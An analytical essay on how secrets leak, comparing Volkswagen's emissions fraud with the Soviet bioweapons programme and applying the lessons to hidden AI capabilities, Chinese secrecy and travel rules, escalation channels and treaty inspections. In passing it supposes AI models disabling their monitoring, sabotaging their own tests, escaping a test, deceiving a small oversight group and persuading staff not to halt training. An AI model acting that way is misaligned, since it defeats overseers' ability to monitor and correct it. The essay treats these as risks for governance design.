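Soon after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when insiders died or left, some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had already leaked falling over time. This is impossible, since a leak cannot be undone. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The results for a constant number of insiders, including those above, did not change. Another reader objected that three cases, one with a leak rate about 60 times the lowest, were too few to support any general value of p.

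In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) makes more fundamental criticisms. Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, which makes p look too high, and nobody knows how many have not. He also counted everyone at an institution as an insider, which makes p look too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The number of insiders matters even more when Grimes applies the model to the moon landing. Hagen suggests that only a few hundred people might have been in a position to expose a fake. With 400 insiders and the same leak rate, the chance of a leak over 50 years is only about 8%. The hoax is still not believable, because Soviet astronomers and others tracked the flight, as Hagen notes. But the good argument against it is that outsiders could check, rather than that 411,000 people could not have kept quiet.

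Hagen also disputes that a single leak is enough to end a secret, and the history of the Soviet programme supports this objection. In 1938, the defence commissar Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to use chemical and bacteriological weapons, and Western newspapers reported it. During the Second World War, Soviet prisoners told German intelligence officers about the laboratories, and the officers passed the information to the Americans in 1945. Some of it was wrong, and the programme continued for almost another half-century.

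### Divided knowledge and shared fear

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, restates the model and again treats leaks as independent events. That assumption does not fit a divided programme or a frightened workforce.

Suppose the 500 people in the example work in two groups of 250, each group knows half the secret, and outsiders will be convinced only if someone from each group talks. The chance that at least one person in a given group leaks during the year is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the chance that both groups leak is about 5%. The chance that the secret holds therefore rises from 61% to 95%, even though each person is as likely to leak as before.

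The effect is probably larger in practice. A scientist who knows that her fragment proves nothing without someone else's has less reason to risk revealing it, because q in the reporting inequality is low. Her decision therefore depends on whether she expects others to reveal theirs.

Fear has a similar effect because it affects everyone at once. Suppose the 500 people are equally likely to work under a harsh regime or a lax one. Each person's annual probability of leaking is 0.0001 under the harsh regime and 0.0019 under the lax one, so the average is still 0.001. If people leaked independently at that average rate, the secret would have a 0.7% chance of lasting ten years. But its chance is 61% under the harsh regime and practically zero under the lax one, or about 30% overall. An outsider who knows only the average leak rate would underestimate the secret's chance of lasting by a factor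 of more than 40.

When a shared fear lifts, leaks also come in clusters. In 1990, as the Soviet Union was weakening, Russian newspapers began to question the official story that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Within about three years, Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, had defected, Yeltsin had admitted the programme existed, and pathologists from Sverdlovsk had published their autopsy findings. If these people had decided independently when to speak, the disclosures would have been spread more evenly over the years after 1979.

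### Differences between the firm and the state

| | Volkswagen | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Unknown; about 40 people deleted documents | Tens of thousands of staff, few with the whole picture |
| What each person knew | Engineers on the project understood the software's purpose | Managers knew their own work but not the decisions at the top |
| Penalties for speaking | Harm to a career, and prosecution for those who had taken part | Prosecution by a state that treated the programme as a military secret |
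| Freedom to leave | Staff could resign and work elsewhere | Citizens needed permission to go abroad |
| Outside measurement | Anyone with a car and the right equipment | Almost none without access to the sites |
| Courts and press | Foreign regulators, prosecutors and a free press | No independent courts, and a controlled press until the late 1980s |
| Time until exposure | 9 years from the first design | About 17 years to the first defector, 20 to an official admission |

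The number of insiders explains little about how long these secrets lasted, since the Soviet programme had far more insiders than Volkswagen's and stayed secret about twice as long. Freedom to leave seems to matter less than one might expect. Volkswagen's engineers could resign whenever they liked, and the Statement of Facts records no punishment of those who objected, but it also records nobody telling a regulator in the eight years before the road tests. People can keep a secret for years without being terrified if their careers depend on it and they share the blame.

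The Soviet state could go much further than Volkswagen to control its staff. Zilinskas describes a 1930s laboratory in a former monastery, where researchers slept in the monks' cells and needed special permission to leave the grounds. The secret police also arrested microbiologists and made them continue their research as prisoners. Biopreparat operated in a less brutal period, so these examples don't show how the state treated Pasechnik's colleagues.

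Outside measurement is the more convincing explanation for why one programme stayed hidden longer than the other. To make money, Volkswagen had to sell the cars that contained the evidence, and outsiders could test them on public roads. It also needed US regulators to certify its cars every model year, so it had to keep repeating the lie to people who could block sales. The Soviet programme had no products to sell and needed no outside approval. The 1972 convention provided for no inspections, and outsiders had only one good chance to take measurements, after an accident.

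After Volkswagen was exposed, American prosecutors could make it agree to a public account, pay for the damage and accept an independent monitor. No court could do this to the Soviet Union, and Russia has since withdrawn much of what it once admitted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, even the programme's leading historians do not know what has been happening inside three of Russia's military biological institutes.

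## Secrecy about AI capabilities in companies and states

Like a closed Soviet laboratory, an unreleased AI model is hard for outsiders to examine, whereas a Volkswagen can be tested on a public road. A satellite can photograph the data centre and the power company can measure its electricity use, but this information doesn't show whether the model can hack into a bank.

### Unreleased models at American companies

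Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The public knew about that result because OpenAI had announced it, but a company can publicise an unreleased model's best score without disclosing its other abilities.

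Some of the delay in releasing models is for safety testing. But a model that speeds up research may be worth more to a developer as an internal tool than as a product, because customers include competitors. Delaney and Acharya note that Google's engineers already had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. They expect developers to have more incentive to hold models back as AI does more of the research.

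A secret that has to last nine months is much easier to keep than Volkswagen's. Suppose each person who knows about a capability has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, about 40 times the highest rate Grimes estimated. If people decide independently, the secret has about a 69% chance of lasting nine months when 50 people know it, and almost no chance when 1,000 do. Kokotajlo expects companies to divide their staff more strictly, and expects AIs that do research to reduce the number of people who need to know. He thinks a few dozen people could end up responsible for judging whether the most advanced models are safe.

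Job changes weaken this secrecy, but mostly to the benefit of rivals. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to hire experts from other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. A researcher who moves has a good idea of what the old employer's models can do, and the new employer has little reason to publish that information. Companies also share some information deliberately. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an industry arrangement for sharing "capabilities of concern" through the Frontier Model Forum, but describes the details as unclear.

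Journalists can reach the public directly, as The Information did with its report on Astra. Such a report may reveal that a technique exists without providing the test results needed to judge how dangerous it is. Investors want evidence of progress, so companies have more reason to show them impressive results early than to show them a log in which the model disabled its monitoring.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the major Western developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

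### What Chinese secrecy law asks of staff

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download and test the models. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that China apparently shares its best models while American companies keep even older ones closed. Outsiders can therefore check a released Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one, but they can't check a model that its developer hasn't released.

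This openness may shrink. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials discussed options including keeping the most capable future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). China has since introduced AI export controls, although Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* says they are "not the end of open weight".

China's law on state secrets is much stricter than a company's confidentiality policy. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) prints the Chinese text that took effect in May 2024. Employers must vet people who work in secret posts, and those people must sign a secrecy pledge and get approval before going abroad. When they leave the post, the law limits their travel and the jobs they may take for a period, and their duty of secrecy continues afterwards.

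Any citizen who discovers that a state secret has leaked, or may leak, must promptly report it. The same articles do not require citizens to report a danger that the secret conceals. If an evaluator in a secret post found that a model could sabotage its own tests and a colleague leaked the finding, this law would require her to report the leak, but she would need another rule to know where to escalate the finding itself.

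The law covers state secrets, and no public evidence shows that these include test results at private developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. In unclear cases, national or provincial secrecy authorities decide. An employee may therefore be unsure whether a result is an ordinary trade secret or something she could go to prison for revealing, and it is safest for her to say nothing.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

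In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private Chinese firms now needed official approval to travel abroad. Some engineers had previously only had to report their plans. The Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says the authorities decide whom to restrict based on people's importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither establishes how many people the limits affect.

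The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, bilingual text, 2026) gives Chinese ministries a separate power to stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The ministries do not have to notify the person if doing so could affect national security. The regulation took effect on 15 September. It sets no maximum length for these bans (National Law Review, *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, 2026).

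The regulation is narrower than some coverage suggested. It applies only when there has been a violation, and Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) concludes that the authorities may not use it against someone merely because of their occupation or employer. Immigration officials told the state-run Global Times that ordinary travel would continue as before (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). But this reassurance does not cover the approval requirement that Bloomberg described, which does select people for the work they do.

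The travel limits are reportedly meant to keep technology and talent in China, and there is no public evidence that officials have used them to suppress a safety warning. They could still discourage warnings, because an engineer who needs permission to travel, even for a family holiday, has a good reason to avoid upsetting the people who grant it.

### What Chinese developers report to the authorities

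China's deadlines for reporting incidents are far shorter than California's. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that since November 2025, network operators have had at most four hours to report incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information. Most operators report to the provincial office of the internet regulator, according to Mondaq's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect*.

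But Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* defines an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or its data. The four-hour reporting deadline would probably apply if a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company's servers and did enough damage. The developer would probably have no duty to report an unreleased model that showed the same ability in a sealed test, because the test would cause no harm.

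Developers must also file information about AI services for the public, including their risk management, technical documentation and security assessments, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). This requirement probably does not cover a model that only staff use. The article on AI added to China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 does not change this because, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, it creates no new binding obligations for developers.

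These rules do give officials information that the public never sees. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought the rules gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. Voluntary publication by Chinese firms looks weaker. None were among the five developers that the institute named in July 2026 for publishing fuller safety frameworks. There are signs of change, as headlines from Concordia AI that autumn mention a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of the model GLM-5.3.

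Staff in China who report a danger appear to have little protection. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Chinese legal experts added whistleblower protection to a draft AI law in 2025, but the leading expert drafts have no legal effect, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). China appears to have no AI-specific protection like California's in force, though its other laws may cover some reports.

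### Silence is weak evidence of concealment

Foreign observers know little about what happens inside Chinese developers and public bodies. In June 2025, for example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how little anyone had reported about China's new counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A lack of reports can mean that someone hid the facts, but it can also mean that nothing happened, that a company told a regulator in confidence, or that nobody translated the announcement.

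Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a secret model far ahead of its public ones. If it had one, there would be a 90% chance of hearing nothing about it this year. If it had none, she would certainly hear nothing. After a year of silence, the chance that the secret model exists is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

The silence has lowered her estimate only slightly. Evidence of concealment would be something like two versions of the same test report, or an instruction to delete a log. Analysts should apply the same standard to American developers, who also stay silent about their unreleased models for long periods.

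### Lawful channels in a classified project

A government that ran frontier AI development itself could keep secrets in ways a company cannot. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the United States took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.

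Staff would need security clearances and would probably see only the parts of the project their jobs required. An evaluator might know that a model had escaped from a test without knowing that another team had seen the same thing. The government could prosecute her for telling a journalist. Officials could also end her career by withdrawing her clearance, and American courts rarely review the merits of such decisions.

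The evaluator could still report to people with the clearance to hear her. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within the agency. A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so she would have a much better case if someone had falsified a test than if leaders had read an accurate result and gone ahead.

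Leaders can obstruct this channel too. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it credible and urgent. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it within weeks. Without that notice, they might not have received it.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

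Kokotajlo argues that nobody should develop AGI in secret. He expects leaders to want secrecy because they fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down by the government. The few people who knew about the models would then make every important safety decision, with too little expertise and a strong motive to believe they had been careful. A deceptive model would have to fool only this small group. The group would also have unprecedented power over everyone else if the model did exactly what they wanted.

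He also predicts that the leaders would tell the White House. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Although this is speculation, it identifies a weakness in the official channels, which depend on someone in government being willing to act against the project.

One security argument for secrecy is that it helps protect models from theft. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs cost almost $1 billion, so a hostile state might prefer to steal a finished model. An unreleased model would be the best target, because it would put the thief months ahead of the public. Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 matched the second of five levels, the fifth of which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. Each additional person with access is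 another person a spy could bribe or hack. Delaying release can also give defenders time to use the new model to find and fix software flaws before criminals get a similar one.

These positions are closer than they look because they concern different secrets. Kokotajlo does not want terrorists to have the weights, and Delaney and Acharya want the government to require more information about internal models. Someone who steals the weights has the model, and someone who learns a training technique may be able to build a similar one, but someone who reads that a model passed 80% of hacking tests learns only that such a score is possible.

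Even that can encourage a rival to try harder. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, and that China's leaders would find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His claim about rivals' speed is hard to test, and the alarm at OpenAI over the Astra report suggests that some insiders still think news can speed up a race. But that alarm was about a technique, so it supports secrecy about methods more than secrecy about test scores.

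Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal scores once models reach agreed levels, publish their safety cases, and let employees criticise them without approval. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use, which he thinks would multiply the brainpower devoted to safety by 10 to 1,000. This is the hardest proposal to reconcile with the risk of theft, since a spy agency could try to recruit any of those researchers. Publishing scores would weaken security much less and would still let the public know that a dangerous capability exists.

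One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that publicity might not spread power, because the government could take control of the project. That is a good reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, but Congress and the courts could do even less about a project they didn't know existed.

### Escalation and dissent inside a secret project

If a government chose secrecy anyway, it would need better internal reporting than a company, since outsiders could correct fewer of its mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, each time effective computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. The level that triggers a report should be well below the one that triggers a pause. Reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk monitoring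 team, so a single manager could not easily suppress one.

For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write an alert, and the National Security Agency sent it to all the recipients at once. An alert sent this way cannot get lost among several levels of managers, although the agency could still refuse to transmit it.

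An evaluator who disagrees with a decision needs a slower process. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel like that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The panel must try to resolve the dispute, whereas the channels at some agencies only make sure that leaders hear about it. The employee can appeal, which OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not allow. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, but the details may still identify her, as they may with a hotline.

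Legal protection for people who use such a channel is uncertain. The US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" for federal dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

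Her boldest proposal is to let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The employee would contact a designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it tried to persuade them not to stop the run. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and only more senior people could extend it. A saboteur could abuse this power, but an hour's delay would do much less harm than a model escaping.

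A board of technical experts would have final authority, with binding powers from Congress. Like OpenAI's directors, its members might find those powers hard to use. A president who thought China was about to win would be under great pressure to overrule them, and the public would not know that they had objected.

### Insiders as treaty inspectors

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to know whether others were cheating. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralised American project to develop technical ways to check this, including controls built into chips. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference has proposed a framework centred on the United Nations, with cross-border evaluations, early warnings and emergency responses, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Some ideas for an AI treaty also rely on the people who build the models, by letting inspectors interview them,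 protecting them when they report a violation, and offering them asylum.

Weapons inspections provide a precedent. In 2002, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Many scientists refused to talk unless an Iraqi official or a tape recorder was in the room. Some governments took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq turned out to have no active programme to build them. The scientists may have been afraid, so their refusal was little evidence of what they knew.

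| Method | What it could detect | How a state could frustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Hide the work in a data centre with a legitimate use |
| Chip registers and controls built into chips | Missing chips or forbidden training runs | Obtain chips outside the system |
| Interviews | The purpose of a run, skipped tests, undeclared models | Coach staff, or keep those who know away from inspectors |
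| Protected reporting | Unknown sites and falsified records | Watch communications and threaten reprisals |
| Asylum | A detailed account from someone beyond the state's reach | Refuse permission to travel, or keep the family at home |

Choosing interviewees at random would make coaching harder, but people also have to feel safe enough to tell the truth. Suppose 10 of a developer's 200 researchers know about a forbidden training run, and inspectors interview 20 researchers at random. The inspectors have about a 66% chance of interviewing at least one of the 10. If each person who knows would tell the truth with a probability of 10%, the inspectors have about a 10% chance of learning about the run. If protection raised that probability to 50%, the same number of interviews would give them about a 40% chance.

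Asylum protects only people who can leave their country. China's reported limits on executives' families would make defection much harder, whatever their purpose. The United States also requires people with security clearances to report their foreign travel. A treaty could require governments to let selected staff and their families travel to interviews abroad, as the resolution on Iraq did. If a government refused, other countries could see that it had violated the treaty.

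Insiders can also be wrong, or lie to win asylum, but inspectors could check some claims against technical evidence. If an engineer reports a secret training run in March, inspectors can look for a matching rise in the building's electricity use and ask for the chip records. The engineer can also explain what an ordinary-looking rise was for. A better training method that needed few chips would be the hardest violation to confirm, because satellites and meters would record little and inspectors might have only the engineer's word.
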